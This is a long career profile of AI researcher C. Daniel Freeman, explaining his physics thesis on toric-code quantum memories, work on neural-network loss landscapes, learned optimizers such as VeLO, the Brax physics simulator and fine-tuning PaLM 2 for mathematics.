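# C. Daniel Freeman's career, from physics at Berkeley to Google Brain and Anthropic

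## Doctoral years at Berkeley: quantum memories and neural-network loss landscapes

C. Daniel Freeman is an artificial-intelligence researcher at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. He trained as a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, then spent nearly six years at Google working on learned optimizers, physics simulation and language models. He moved to Anthropic in November 2023. In 2026 he was publishing with its Frontier Red Team on language models that operate robots. The team tests what Anthropic's models can do in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and robotics.

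Most of his work since physics concerns neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, usually arranged in layers. The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and training adjusts the parameters to lower it. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly changes the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A learned optimizer is a second neural network that makes those changes in place of a hand-written rule such as Adam. A language model, such as Claude, is a neural network trained to predict text. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding the results of its actions. This improves the agent's policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that turns what it observes into its next action.

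According to The Org's *Daniel Freeman*, a staff profile on a business-directory site, he holds bachelor's degrees in physics and mathematics from Texas A&M University and did undergraduate research there. That profile is the only source for the degrees. It also lists him as working under Birgitta Whaley at Berkeley, which matches the university's thesis record. He is neither the clinical psychologist nor the mathematician of the same name. His thesis, *The Toric Code at Finite Temperature*, carries his full name, Christian Daniel Freeman, and lists Whaley and Joel Moore as advisers. The papers it draws on date from 2014 to August 2017, and a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation supported him throughout that work.

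### Storing a qubit against heat

Noise easily corrupts a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. The usual remedy is to spread the qubit's information over many physical qubits and keep measuring them for errors, which takes a lot of hardware. A memory that preserved its contents without constant correction, as a magnetic disk does, would need far less hardware. Alexei Kitaev's toric code was the first quantum code that could do this in some noisy environments.

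The model is a square grid, L squares on a side, with its opposite edges joined to form a torus, the shape of a doughnut. Every link holds a spin, which can serve as a physical qubit, so there are N = 2L² spins. Each corner and each square has a check on the four spins around it, and the energy is lowest when every check passes. Four states pass every check, enough to store two qubits, and only a measurement along a loop running right round the torus can tell them apart. At zero temperature the stored state is very well protected, because a local disturbance has to act on a chain of about L spins to change it, and the effect of such chains shrinks exponentially as L grows.

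Heat can get past this protection with little energy. When the warm surroundings flip one spin, the two checks at its ends fail. Physicists treat these failures as particles, called defects. Creating the pair takes an energy Δ, but moving a defect to the next corner takes no additional energy, so the two wander at random until they meet and annihilate. Usually they meet near where they started and do no harm. But if one of them has first gone around the torus an odd number of times, the memory ends up in a different one of the four states, and the checks can't detect the error because they all pass again.

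How cold must the device be to keep such pairs rare? Freeman, Herdman and colleagues (2014), in *Relaxation dynamics of the toric code in contact with a thermal reservoir*, set the expected number of defects to about one, N·e^(−Δ/T) ~ 1, which gives a crossover temperature

T* ~ Δ / ln N.

The formula gives the scaling of T* without the constant factor. If that constant is set to 1, T* ≈ 0.19Δ for L = 10 (200 spins) and T* ≈ 0.10Δ for L = 100 (20,000 spins), so a hundredfold increase in spins roughly halves T*. For an infinite grid, T* falls to zero, consistent with earlier proofs that heat destroys the toric code's protection at any temperature above zero.

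Their simulations, on grids up to 128 squares on a side, showed two kinds of failure. Below T*, a single wandering pair causes the failure, and the error rate grows as L²/ln L. An escaped pair in this regime had about a 0.47/ln L chance of winding round the torus, or roughly one in ten at L = 100. Above T*, the grid fills with defects and the error rate grows only as L. A larger grid therefore protects better against non-thermal disturbances but worse against heat, so an intermediate size is best. Freeman and his co-authors expected to find that size below T*.

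The second half of the thesis is about correcting errors. In *Engineering autonomous error correction in stabilizer codes at finite temperature*, Freeman, Herdman and Whaley (2016) looked for a way to do this without measurement. Their basic operation shifts a defect by one place if exactly one is present and otherwise does nothing. Applying it in a fixed order over a short stretch of the memory always brings any two defects there side by side at some point, and the cold surroundings then absorb them. If the shifts come too fast, they separate pairs that were about to vanish, and the memory fails sooner than it would have without correction.

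The protocol extended the memory's lifetime by a constant factor. It could not make the lifetime keep growing with the size of the memory, because known theorems limit what purely local schemes of this kind can achieve in one or two dimensions. Freeman and his coauthors argued that a constant factor could still determine whether slow hardware can keep up with its errors. They simulated the protocol on a one-dimensional chain of spins and only sketched a version for the toric code.

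To get past this limit, he had to reintroduce some measurement. In *Stable quantum memories with limited measurement*, Freeman, Sarovar and colleagues (2017) measured three of every seven sites along the chain and used the timing of the detected defects and the distances between them to estimate which ones belonged together. Below a temperature of about 0.155, in units of the chain's coupling energy, the lifetime grew exponentially with the length of the chain. Fewer measurements lowered this threshold but did not eliminate it. The result assumes that readout is nearly instantaneous compared with everything else in the system, and the paper again only sketches the extension to the toric code.

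### Why training rarely gets stuck

While still in the physics department, Freeman wrote a machine-learning paper with Joan Bruna, who was then at New York University and on leave from Berkeley. *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* (Freeman and Bruna, 2016) appeared at ICLR 2017, one of the field's main conferences. It addresses the standing puzzle of why gradient descent trains large networks well in practice. One can picture the loss as a landscape, with a horizontal direction for every parameter and the loss as the height. Gradient descent only goes downhill, so it ought to end up in whatever valley it starts above, and many valleys could be bad ones.

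A low-loss path between two low-loss states of a neural network is desirable. The analogous path in a quantum memory such as the toric code is harmful, because the memory loses information when it can move between two low-energy states with little energy.

The paper's main tool is the level set. If F(θ) is the loss at parameters θ, the level set at λ is the set of all θ with F(θ) ≤ λ. It is connected if any two of its points are joined by a continuous path within the set.

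If the level sets are connected at every height, no poor strict local minimum can exist. Suppose θ₁ is a strict local minimum, so every nearby point is higher, and a better point θ₂ exists elsewhere. Both points belong to the level set at height F(θ₁), so some path runs from θ₁ to θ₂ without rising above that height. But the path has to leave θ₁ through nearby points, which are all higher, and this is a contradiction. The converse fails, since a landscape could have several separate valleys of exactly equal depth. Flat-bottomed valleys need more care, because a connected level set guarantees only that a way down exists somewhere along the edge of the flat part.

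For networks without nonlinearity, connectedness holds if the hidden layers (those between input and output) are wide enough. Kenji Kawaguchi had already shown that such networks have no poor local minima. Freeman and Bruna gave a shorter proof and, for two-layer networks, extended the result to training with a penalty on large parameters.

Real networks are nonlinear, and "half-rectified" refers to the most common nonlinearity, the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With ReLUs the guarantee disappears, as a small example shows. Suppose points in the plane are drawn from two Gaussian clusters, labelled Z = +1 and Z = −1, and a network with one hidden layer of two units has to predict each point's offset from its cluster's centre, multiplied by Z. One good solution assigns a unit to each cluster. Swapping the two units gives a second, equally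 good solution, and as the clusters shrink both can have a loss arbitrarily close to zero.

Exchanging the rows of the two-by-two matrix of hidden weights turns one solution into the other and flips the sign of the determinant, so any continuous path between them must pass through a point where the determinant is zero. At that point the two units respond to the same direction in the plane, and the loss is at least 1/2. The set of weights with loss below 1/2 is therefore disconnected.

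An adversary who picks the data can make the trick work for any ReLU architecture by having the network itself generate the correct answers, then permuting its hidden units. No guarantee can therefore hold for every dataset. Freeman and Bruna instead prove, in their Theorem 2.4, a limit on how much the loss must rise between two solutions in a network with one hidden layer. If two parameter settings each have a loss of at most λ, a continuous path joins them on which the loss never exceeds the larger of λ and a quantity ε.

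The size of ε depends on how much slack the networks have. Suppose the hidden layer has m units. ε is small if some smaller number l of units could do the task well alone, and if each of the two networks could manage with only m − l of its units after turning their weight vectors slightly. The proof builds the path from exactly those ingredients. Starting from the first network, it

- re-fits the output weights, which is a convex problem and needs no climb above the two ends;
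- squeezes the network into m − l units, the only leg where the theorem has to allow for extra climbing;
- fills the l idle units with the best possible l-unit solution and shifts the output over to them.

The same legs in reverse order lead to the second network.

As the hidden layer widens, ε goes to zero at a stated rate of ε = O(m^(−1/n)), where n is the number of inputs. Intuitively, a very wide layer must contain many units that point in nearly the same direction, and merging them raises the loss only slightly. But the number of distinct directions grows exponentially with n. Halving the bound takes 2^n times as many hidden units, which is four times as many for two inputs and about a thousand times as many for ten. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, the factor is a 237-digit number. The bound therefore explains why width should help, but it guarantees nothing about a network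 anyone could build. The stated rate is also slightly stronger than what the appendix proves. The proof does take ε to zero, but for any permitted choice of its constants the exponent is slightly weaker than 1/n, and one term shrinks at a speed that depends on the data.

The theorem also covers only networks with one hidden layer, though Freeman and Bruna thought an extension to more layers was "within reach". It concerns the oracle risk, the average loss over the whole distribution the data come from, whereas training lowers the empirical risk, the average loss over a finite set of examples. Freeman and Bruna call this gap a big limitation. A network with more parameters than examples can fit the examples trivially, so the asymptotic argument does not apply to the empirical risk without changes.

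### Stringing networks together

Since the theory could not reach networks of practical interest, the authors went looking for the paths directly. Their algorithm, Dynamic String Sampling, works like this:

1. Choose a target loss L₀ and train two networks from different random starting points until both reach it.
2. Draw the straight line between their parameter settings and measure the loss along it. If it stays below L₀, the two are connected.
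3. If it does not, take a point on the line, either the midpoint or a peak of the loss, and train a new network from there down to L₀. This is a "bead" on the string.
4. Test the two shorter lines on either side of the bead, and insert further beads wherever the loss is still too high.
5. Stop when every line on the string stays below L₀.

A finished string shows that the two networks are connected at that loss. Its length divided by the straight-line distance between its ends gives a rough measure of how crooked the level set is. The ratio is 1 for a convex, bowl-shaped landscape and increases with longer detours.

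On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the ratio stayed very low even for networks close to the best accuracy then known. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the landscape was already strongly non-convex at a test accuracy of 80 percent, which the paper calls modest. The same pattern appeared in a small language model, a recurrent network trained to predict the next word in text from the Penn Treebank. Pairs of these models were easy to connect while their predictions were poor, but the paths between them became less direct once the predictions improved past a certain point.

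Freeman and Bruna managed to connect the networks for every dataset and architecture they tried, except in one case designed to be impossible, which paired a twelve-parameter network with a copy of it that had two hidden units swapped. The search never converged there, as their theory predicts, but a failed search doesn't prove that no path exists. The evidence on how fast the paths lengthen is looser than the abstract suggests. Freeman and Bruna write there that the level sets become "exponentially more curvy" as the loss falls, but in the experimental section they describe growth that roughly follows a power law. Even where a connecting path exists, gradient descent can slow down badly near saddle points, a problem the paper leaves aside.

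The central observation has held up well, and later work strengthened it. In 2018 two groups, one led by Timur Garipov and the other by Felix Draxler, independently found low-loss paths between separately trained modern image networks. Garipov and colleagues named the phenomenon mode connectivity, the term still used, and showed that a path with a single bend is often enough. Much of the crookedness that Freeman and Bruna measured therefore probably came from their greedy search, which trains each bead without trying to keep the string short. Garipov and colleagues also pointed out the main weakness of the earlier experiments, which had trouble on CIFAR-10 at 80 percent.

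In 2019 Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues extended the theory to multilayer networks by assuming that a trained network still works after losing many of its units, a condition similar to the compressibility in Theorem 2.4. Symmetries like the swapped units in the two-Gaussian example also proved important. Freeman and Bruna had left open whether to require connectedness only up to such symmetries. Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that straight low-loss lines connect most trained solutions once their hidden units are suitably reordered. The next year Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues found such lines between independently trained CIFAR-10 networks, though the networks had to be very wide. By 2025 Alexander Theus and colleagues had extended the idea to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, using a broader class of symmetries than reordering. None of these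 results makes the 2017 bound a useful guarantee for a particular network.

The paper's acknowledgements thank Maithra Raghu and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein for "enlightening discussions". Sohl-Dickstein later co-authored work on learned optimizers with Freeman at Google. The two were evidently in touch before Freeman worked there, but the acknowledgement is not evidence of how he was hired. The Org dates Freeman's time at Google from January 2018 and lists his positions as research intern, AI resident and software engineer.

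## World models and learned optimizers at Google Brain

Freeman's profile in The Org, a directory, lists him at Google until October 2023. His papers list him at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, from a learned-optimizer paper first released in October 2018 to one from November 2022, but they don't confirm his job titles. The directory profile is the only source for his internship, his residency and the exact dates.

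Freeman's most frequent co-author at Google Brain was Luke Metz, who led its largest learned-optimizer project and left before the final stages. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who like Freeman had a Berkeley doctorate, supervised the project. Between 2018 and 2022 Freeman wrote at least six papers on learned optimizers with both men, and Metz was first author of all six. Metz later joined the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and Fortune (2026) reported in January that he was returning to OpenAI. According to his ICLR biography, Sohl-Dickstein invented diffusion models, now a standard way to generate images.

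Freeman is first author on *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019). According to the Milken Institute's speaker profile *David Ha*, Ha led Google Brain's research team in Japan and now runs Sakana AI, which he co-founded. Freeman and Metz share equal credit for *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), which explains a problem that recurs throughout the learned-optimizer work.

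### A world model trained only on reward

In reinforcement learning, a world model is a network that predicts the next observation from the agent's current observation and action. Researchers usually train it on recorded experience to predict as accurately as possible. Freeman and colleagues wanted to know whether a useful model could emerge without such training. They argued that brains contain models of the world, which arose because evolution selected for survival, not explicitly for prediction.

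Their method, observational dropout, hides most of the world from the agent. At each time step:

1. The environment changes in response to the agent's last action.
2. With probability p, the agent receives the real observation.
3. Otherwise it receives the world model's output, which the model computes from the last action and the previous observation the agent received, whether real or generated.
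4. The policy chooses the next action without knowing which kind of observation it got.
5. The environment gives a reward that depends only on its real state.

Training adjusts the policy and the world model together to raise the total reward, by trying many perturbed versions of both and moving towards the more successful ones. It never compares the model's output with the observation it replaced, so if the model learns to predict, it does so because prediction raised the reward.

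In the main test, a cart had to swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there. The agent still solved this task when it received one real observation in ten, and it succeeded about half the time when it received one in twenty.

To find out what the world models had learned, Freeman and his coauthors discarded the original policies, trained new ones entirely inside the models, and then let them control the real cart. The best models for this came from agents that had seen only 3 to 5 percent of real observations. Agents that saw much more didn't need a model, so they never learned one. Some of the new policies swung the real pole up but balanced it only briefly. In one model the pole came to rest at a tilt, which the real pole cannot do. An agent can balance the pole with only an occasional real observation, so training did little to make the model accurate for balancing. The swing-up is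 harder, and the model had captured the essentials of that part of the task.

A conventional model of the same size, trained explicitly to predict, produced worse policies in this test, but not after the authors made it ten times wider.

A wrong model can still work because a controller that keeps correcting errors needs only roughly the right response to each. Near the upright position, a single matrix of coefficients describes the pole's motion. A controller designed to stabilise an imaginary pole, described by a random matrix, will often stabilise the real one too.

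In a grid world with apples to collect and fires to avoid, a typical model learned to predict what the agent would see after moving down or right, but not up or left, which was enough for the agent to do well. A convolutional model, which treats every part of the grid alike, beat a fully connected one with almost nine times as many parameters. In a car-racing game, the agent could still drive with 70 percent of the frames missing, though its model sometimes predicted a bend that wasn't there until the next real frame corrected it.

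These environments are small, and a separate network, trained to reconstruct images, had already compressed each frame into a short list of numbers for the racing agent. The results support the claim that an agent can get by with a partial and partly false model, but they don't show that reward alone would produce a good model of anything as complicated as a real street.

### Training an optimizer

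In symbols, gradient descent on a network's parameters w is

w ← w − αg,

where g is the gradient of the loss and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Adam adjusts each parameter's step using running averages of its past gradients and their squares. In a learned optimizer, a network U with parameters θ of its own computes the step:

w ← w − U(g, …; θ).

*Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2018) describes a very small learned optimizer with about a thousand parameters. Freeman was the fourth of five authors. For each parameter of the network being trained, the optimizer received the gradient, the parameter's current value, running averages of past gradients over several time spans, and the step number. It produced a direction and a step size, and their product was the update.

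Finding a good θ requires an outer loop around ordinary training. This loop picks a task, such as training a small image classifier, and starts the classifier from random parameters. The optimizer then trains the classifier for perhaps thousands of steps. The outer loop measures how well the classifier was trained, changes θ to improve the result, and moves on to another task.

The obvious way to change θ is gradient descent again, this time differentiating through the whole inner training run. *Gradients are Not All You Need* sets out why this fails. Write s_t for the state of any step-by-step computation at step t, here the parameters w, and let s_{t+1} = f(s_t, θ). A small change in θ affects the next state directly, and also through the state it has already disturbed:

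ds_{t+1}/dθ = J_t · ds_t/dθ + b_t.

Here b_t is the direct effect, and J_t = ∂s_{t+1}/∂s_t is the Jacobian, the matrix that tells how a small change in one state carries over to the next. Applying the rule repeatedly from a fixed starting state gives

ds_T/dθ = Σ_k J_{T−1} J_{T−2} ⋯ J_{k+1} b_k, with k running from 0 to T−1.

The influence of an early step is multiplied by a long product of Jacobians. Suppose the state is a single number and every Jacobian equals 1.1. After 100 steps the product is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. With a factor of 0.9 it is about 0.00003, so the early steps have almost no influence. Over 10,000 steps, the length of the inner runs in the 2018 paper, a factor of 1.1 gives a number with 414 digits.

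Such factors arise easily. For plain gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, the Jacobian is 1 − αh, where α is the learning rate. A learning rate just 5 percent above the stability limit of 2/h gives a factor of size 1.1.

The resulting gradient is mathematically correct, but in a chaotic system it describes only a tiny neighbourhood of θ. Metz and colleagues had shown this by training a small network with Adam for 40 steps. Learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484 led to drastically different networks. Averaging over random runs reduces the noise too slowly. If the noise grows by a factor of 13,800, cancelling it takes 13,800², or about 190 million, runs.

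In the 2021 paper, Freeman and his co-authors found the same explosion in molecular simulation, in learned optimizers and in Brax, a physics simulator, where a simulated ant had to learn to walk. Backpropagating the reward through 400 simulation steps produced no useful policy, despite an extensive search over settings. Cutting off the gradient after a set number of steps worked only when that number fell within a narrow range, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs no simulator gradients easily beat every attempt that used them. The instability is not universal. For their learned-optimizer plot, the researchers chose the clearest example from ten candidates, and they note that many other directions in parameter space were smooth.

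Cutting gradients short causes its own problem, as the 2018 paper showed with Adam's learning rate. The rate started close to its best value, but when the outer loop used only a few steps at a time, it lowered the rate and made training worse. It gave too little weight to the early steps, where a higher rate worked better.

Evolution strategies avoid the product of Jacobians by treating the inner run as a black box. They add random noise to θ, run the training, and shift θ towards the noise that gave lower losses. The noise also smooths the jagged loss surface, but the method generally becomes less efficient as θ gets larger.

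The 2018 paper computed both estimates and weighted each by the inverse of its variance. Early in outer training, the backpropagated estimate's variance was about five orders of magnitude lower than the other's. Later its variance was about twenty orders of magnitude higher, so the weighting removed that estimate almost entirely. The resulting optimizer trained small image networks faster than tuned Adam in actual running time, which the authors believed no learned optimizer had done before. But they had trained it for only one architecture, a three-layer network with 20,000 parameters.

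### VeLO

In *VeLO* (2022), Metz, Harrison and colleagues tried to turn this into an optimizer for nearly everything. They trained it with evolution strategies alone, without backpropagating through the inner training run.

VeLO uses two networks to compute parameter updates. For each block of parameters, such as the weights of one layer, a recurrent network takes in summary statistics of the gradients, recent changes in the loss, and the fraction of the planned run already completed. Its output sets the weights of a much smaller network, which computes the update for each parameter in the block. The larger network therefore runs once per block rather than once per parameter, which saves computation.

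The outer loop generated tasks at random, varying the kind of network, its size, the dataset and the loss function. Some tasks were to train other learned optimizers. Each inner run went to completion, and the outer loop scored it by its final training loss. Outer training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months.

To test VeLO, the team assembled 83 small tasks, each trainable on one chip in under an hour. They ran VeLO once per task, without tuning, and ran Adam with 15 different learning rates. VeLO needed fewer steps than Adam on every task. It was more than four times faster on about half of them, and more than 16 times faster on 14 percent. The team also tried a thousand settings per task for NAdamW, a more flexible relative of Adam and a stronger baseline. VeLO still beat it on over 85 percent of the tasks.

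The 83 tasks resembled the ones VeLO had trained on, and the paper reports problems on tasks that differed more. VeLO fell behind on models with more than roughly 500 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned standard optimizer, even with four times as much data per step. Its performance also deteriorated on runs approaching 200,000 steps, and it performed poorly when a run continued past its planned end.

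Freeman was the third of eleven authors. The contributions statement credits him with work on VeLO's design, infrastructure and text, and with the reinforcement-learning experiments, which were among VeLO's failures. On Brax's ant task, an agent trained with VeLO learned to walk under one training method but earned considerably less reward than with Adam. Under another method, it only learned to stand still. VeLO had never been trained on reinforcement learning, so this was a deliberate test of how well it generalized.

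The following year Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, mostly at the University of Edinburgh, independently tested VeLO in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023). They compared it with five standard optimizers at default settings on four larger workloads from MLCommons, an industry benchmark, measuring how long each took to reach a fixed target. A score of 1 means the optimizer was the fastest on every workload.

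| Optimizer | Training target | Validation target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, planned for 75% of the steps | 0.16 | 0.74 |

The results in the training column are damaging to VeLO, because its outer loop had rewarded low training loss and nobody had tuned its rivals. But VeLO came out ahead in the validation column, which measures performance on data held out from training. Rezk and colleagues attribute this partly to accident, because VeLO takes longer per step and fits the training data less closely, which helps on workloads where a closer fit hurts validation performance.

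The Edinburgh group also disputes that VeLO has no settings to tune, since the user must specify the number of training steps in advance. With the full number, VeLO missed the training target on an advertising dataset and reached it on a molecular one. With 75 percent of that number, the results reversed. VeLO is sensitive to this setting, but the criticism also applies to other optimizers, because the learning-rate schedules that the group used with Adam and its relatives need a planned number of steps too.

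The two papers conflict less than their abstracts suggest. Rezk and colleagues did not rerun the 83 small tasks, so VeLO's large speedups there still stand, at least when measured in training steps. But the case for using 4,000 TPU-months to train VeLO depended on it working well on other people's problems, and it gave no consistent advantage on larger ones.

### Learned optimizers in 2026

AdamW, a variant of Adam, has long been the dominant optimizer for training language models (*The Agentic Researcher*, 2026). Learned optimizers are still rarely used, but research on them has moved quickly, mostly away from VeLO's approach of scaling up.

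*Celo2* (2026) describes a simpler learned optimizer whose outer training took 4.5 GPU-hours. VeLO used about 650,000 times as many chip-hours, though on different hardware. Celo2 still beat both VeLO and well-tuned AdamW on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Long runs have also become less of an obstacle. The optimizer in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) was trained only on 160-step runs and then handled language-model runs of 100,000 steps.

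Hand-written optimizers have improved in the meantime. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) presents an improved version of Celo2 that outperformed well-tuned AdamW on every task tested. But Muon, a newer hand-written optimizer, reached the lowest validation loss on a 1.3-billion-parameter language model.

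## The Brax simulator and language models at Google

Freeman and five Google colleagues released the simulator Brax in 2021, with Freeman as first author. Brax computes how a physical system moves, so researchers can train or test a policy without a real robot. The walking ant on which VeLO did poorly is a Brax task.

### Physics and learning on one chip

Reinforcement learning often needs millions or billions of steps of simulated experience for one task. In 2021 most simulators ran on ordinary processors (CPUs), while the learning algorithm ran on an accelerator, a chip such as a GPU or Google's TPU that does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. The experience had to travel from one to the other, often between machines. *Brax* (Freeman, Frey and colleagues, 2021) identified this traffic as the main reason experiments took so long. Large laboratories compensated with big clusters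 of CPUs, which most researchers could not afford.

Brax runs both the simulation and the training updates on the accelerator. The team wrote it in JAX, a Google library that compiles numerical Python code for such chips. The compiler combines the two parts into a single program, and the data stay on the chip. Brax also simulates many copies of a scene in parallel. The main speed test used 2,048 ants, which together provided 10 million steps of experience in fewer than 5,000 steps each.

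A scene in Brax is a list of rigid bodies, each with its own position, orientation, velocity and spin. One time step, a hundredth of a second in the paper's sample scene, works like this:

1. Each body moves and turns according to its current velocity and spin.
2. Each joint produces a force and a torque that pull its two bodies back into an arrangement the joint allows.
3. Each motor adds a force or torque that depends on the policy's action.
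4. Each contact produces a change in velocity that keeps the two touching bodies from passing through each other.
5. The simulator adds up the joint and motor terms, updates every velocity, and then applies the changes from contacts.

Steps 2 to 4 all start from the same positions and velocities, so the chip can compute every joint, motor and contact in parallel, across thousands of scenes.

Brax simulated the ant at millions of steps per second on a single accelerator, and at hundreds of millions on an eight-by-eight grid of TPU chips. MuJoCo, the simulator most researchers in the field used, ran at thousands of steps per second on a single CPU thread. Freeman and his co-authors concede that this is probably not a fair comparison, since few people have a TPU grid.

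Training times matter more in practice. In Brax, the ant learned to walk in about ten seconds with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A conventional PPO setup, with MuJoCo running on a 128-core machine, took almost half an hour. Faster physics explains only part of the difference, because the conventional setup's learning code also wasn't compiled or optimized for parallel hardware.

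The release included five tasks: the ant, a humanoid, a two-legged "half-cheetah", a dog-like robot that runs to targets, and a claw that carries a ball. On the type of TPU that Google offered free through Colab, PPO solved all except the humanoid within 500 million steps. A second algorithm, SAC, solved the humanoid within 5 million steps but failed on the claw. Training took seconds to minutes for most tasks, though compiling a complicated one could take longer than training.

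### What the speed cost

MuJoCo describes an elbow by its angle, so the upper arm and forearm can't separate. Brax treats them as two bodies joined by a stiff spring. This keeps the code simple and easy to run in parallel, but the springs jitter. Stiffer springs jitter less but need shorter time steps, and the simulation becomes less stable when a scene contains both heavy and light bodies. A new scene could therefore need a fair amount of hand-tuning.

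Brax also approximated contacts in a way that was not fully physical. It checked every pair of objects that might collide. Ten objects make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so crowded scenes require much more computation.

To measure the resulting loss of accuracy, the team ran a standard test in which a humanoid floats without gravity and flails its limbs. Brax conserved angular momentum unusually well, and its energy errors were similar to those of MuJoCo's simplest integration method. When the same SAC code trained agents in both simulators, rewards rose at similar rates on the ant and the humanoid, with a gap on the half-cheetah. Freeman and colleagues did not test whether a policy trained in Brax would work in MuJoCo or on a real robot.

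The paper's subtitle calls Brax a "differentiable" engine, meaning it can compute gradients, which show how the reward changes with the policy's parameters. The bundled algorithm that used these gradients never produced a policy that could walk, for reasons Freeman and Metz explained later that year.

### Blocks Assemble!

Freeman's next robotics project didn't use Brax. Ghasemipour, Freeman and colleagues (2022) simulated the physics for *Blocks Assemble! Learning to Assemble with Large-Scale Structured Reinforcement Learning* in MuJoCo, using 3,000 CPUs to supply experience to one GPU. A billion steps took about 48 hours. They mentioned Brax and its competitors as a way to use far less hardware once those simulators matured. Kamyar Ghasemipour ran all the experiments, and Freeman helped implement them and design the structures.

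The agent had 16 magnetic blocks and ten simulated seconds to build a given structure. It controlled two virtual grippers that could grab any block directly, without an arm. The team designed 165 structures and kept 24 out of training. The policy was a graph neural network that treated each block as a node. The links between blocks carried most of the information, such as how far a pair was from its intended position.

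After a billion steps, the agent completed 99.9 percent of attempts at the smallest training structures and 87.3 percent at the largest, which had 12 to 16 blocks. It completed 89.6 percent on unseen structures of that larger size. A network without the graph design scored zero throughout. The agent also needed practice on easier structures to build the hardest ones. An agent trained only on a single 16-block structure never learned to build it, while one trained on the full set built it in 90.9 percent of attempts.

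These results depend on grippers that can switch instantly from one block to another, which no robot's grippers can do. When the researchers added a short delay after each switch, the trained agent's success rate fell sharply but recovered within 100 million more training steps. An agent trained with the delay from the start still failed on many structures after 1.5 billion steps.

### Brax in 2026

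Brax's developers have maintained only its reinforcement-learning algorithms since version 0.13.0, according to its page on PyPI, Python's public package index. Piwheels' *brax*, a release listing, dates that version to August 2025. The developers recommend two versions of MuJoCo for accelerators, MJX and MuJoCo Warp, for physics, and MuJoCo Playground for ready-made tasks. They may turn Brax into a pure reinforcement-learning library. SourceForge's *Brax v0.14.2 Release Notes*, from March 2026, list only improvements to PPO.

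Core contributors to MuJoCo and Brax began MJX as a rewrite of MuJoCo in JAX. It replaced a later Brax physics option that used MuJoCo-style joints instead of springs. The speeds in MuJoCo's current documentation complicate the original case for accelerators. With one humanoid in the scene, the JAX version of MJX runs at 950,000 steps per second on an Nvidia A100 GPU and 2.7 million on eight TPU chips. Ordinary MuJoCo reaches 1.8 million on a 64-core CPU, and it slows down less as the scene gets more crowded. Simulating on the accelerator still avoids having to move the data there for training.

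MuJoCo Warp removes many of these bottlenecks on Nvidia GPUs. But it doesn't compute gradients when used through MJX, and its developers have no immediate plans to add them. They recommend the older JAX version only for small scenes and for users who need gradients, so speed has taken priority over differentiability, which was an advertised feature of Brax.

Researchers have also used the approach on real robots. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Brax's second author, Erik Frey, reports training a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under five minutes on two consumer GPUs. After further simulated training on rough terrain, the policy worked outdoors on grass and concrete with no training on the robot itself. Handling objects was harder, and a robot hand turning a cube managed a median of 3.5 successful rotations before it failed.

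Brax still has users. The Air Hockey Challenge's *MJX* page describes training environments built with the Brax library, although the organizers score entries in ordinary MuJoCo. *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026) uses Brax as a baseline and calls it popular in robotics. Newer projects often start from MuJoCo Warp instead, as Zakka, Liao and colleagues did with *mjlab* (2026). GPU simulators still involve compromises, as Brax did in 2021. *GPUSimBench* (2026) reports trade-offs between speed, physical accuracy and repeatability across today's simulators.

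### Fine-tuning for mathematics

By 2023 Google had merged Brain into Google DeepMind, and Freeman's last papers there were about language models. He was third of five authors on *Improving Large Language Model Fine-tuning for Solving Math Problems* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2023), a study led by Yixin Liu, an intern from Yale. The study started from the observation that PaLM 2-L, the large version of Google's model at the time, could often produce a correct solution but couldn't identify which one it was. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the model solved 33.4 percent with a single answer. When it made 64 attempts at each problem, at least one was right 79.4 percent of the time.

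They tried three kinds of fine-tuning, or further training of an already trained model. The simplest trained the model on worked solutions, either the human-written ones in the MATH dataset or more detailed ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.

Next they trained a copy of the model as an evaluator. Given a problem and a proposed solution, it assigned probabilities to the words "correct" and "incorrect", and the solution's score was the share that went to "correct". They grouped the 64 attempts by final answer and used the scores to choose a solution from the eight largest groups. This combined the evaluator's scores with majority voting, which picks the most common answer.

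The last method trained one model to solve problems, then to evaluate solutions, then briefly to solve problems again.

| PaLM 2-L on MATH | Single answer | Majority vote of 64 | Evaluator's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 33.4% | 47.6% | – |
| Human-written solutions | 32.8% | 49.2% | – |
| GPT-4 solutions | 34.8% | 54.2% | – |
| Both sets of solutions | 35.6% | 55.2% | 58.8% |
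| Solve, evaluate, solve | 37.6% | 57.2% | – |

The best recipe scored 11.2 points higher than majority voting with the model before fine-tuning. About two thirds of that gain came from training on worked solutions and the rest from the evaluator. The test had only 500 problems, so the evaluator's 3.6 points amount to 18 problems, and the last method's gain in single answers amounts to 10. The evaluator also needed a large model, since its choices with the smaller PaLM 2-S* were worse than a plain majority vote.

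Liu and his co-authors suspected that the GPT-4 solutions helped because they were more detailed, but the solutions were not always right. The one printed in the appendix gives 320,000 as the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, which is impossible because a factor of 200,000 cannot be larger than 200,000.

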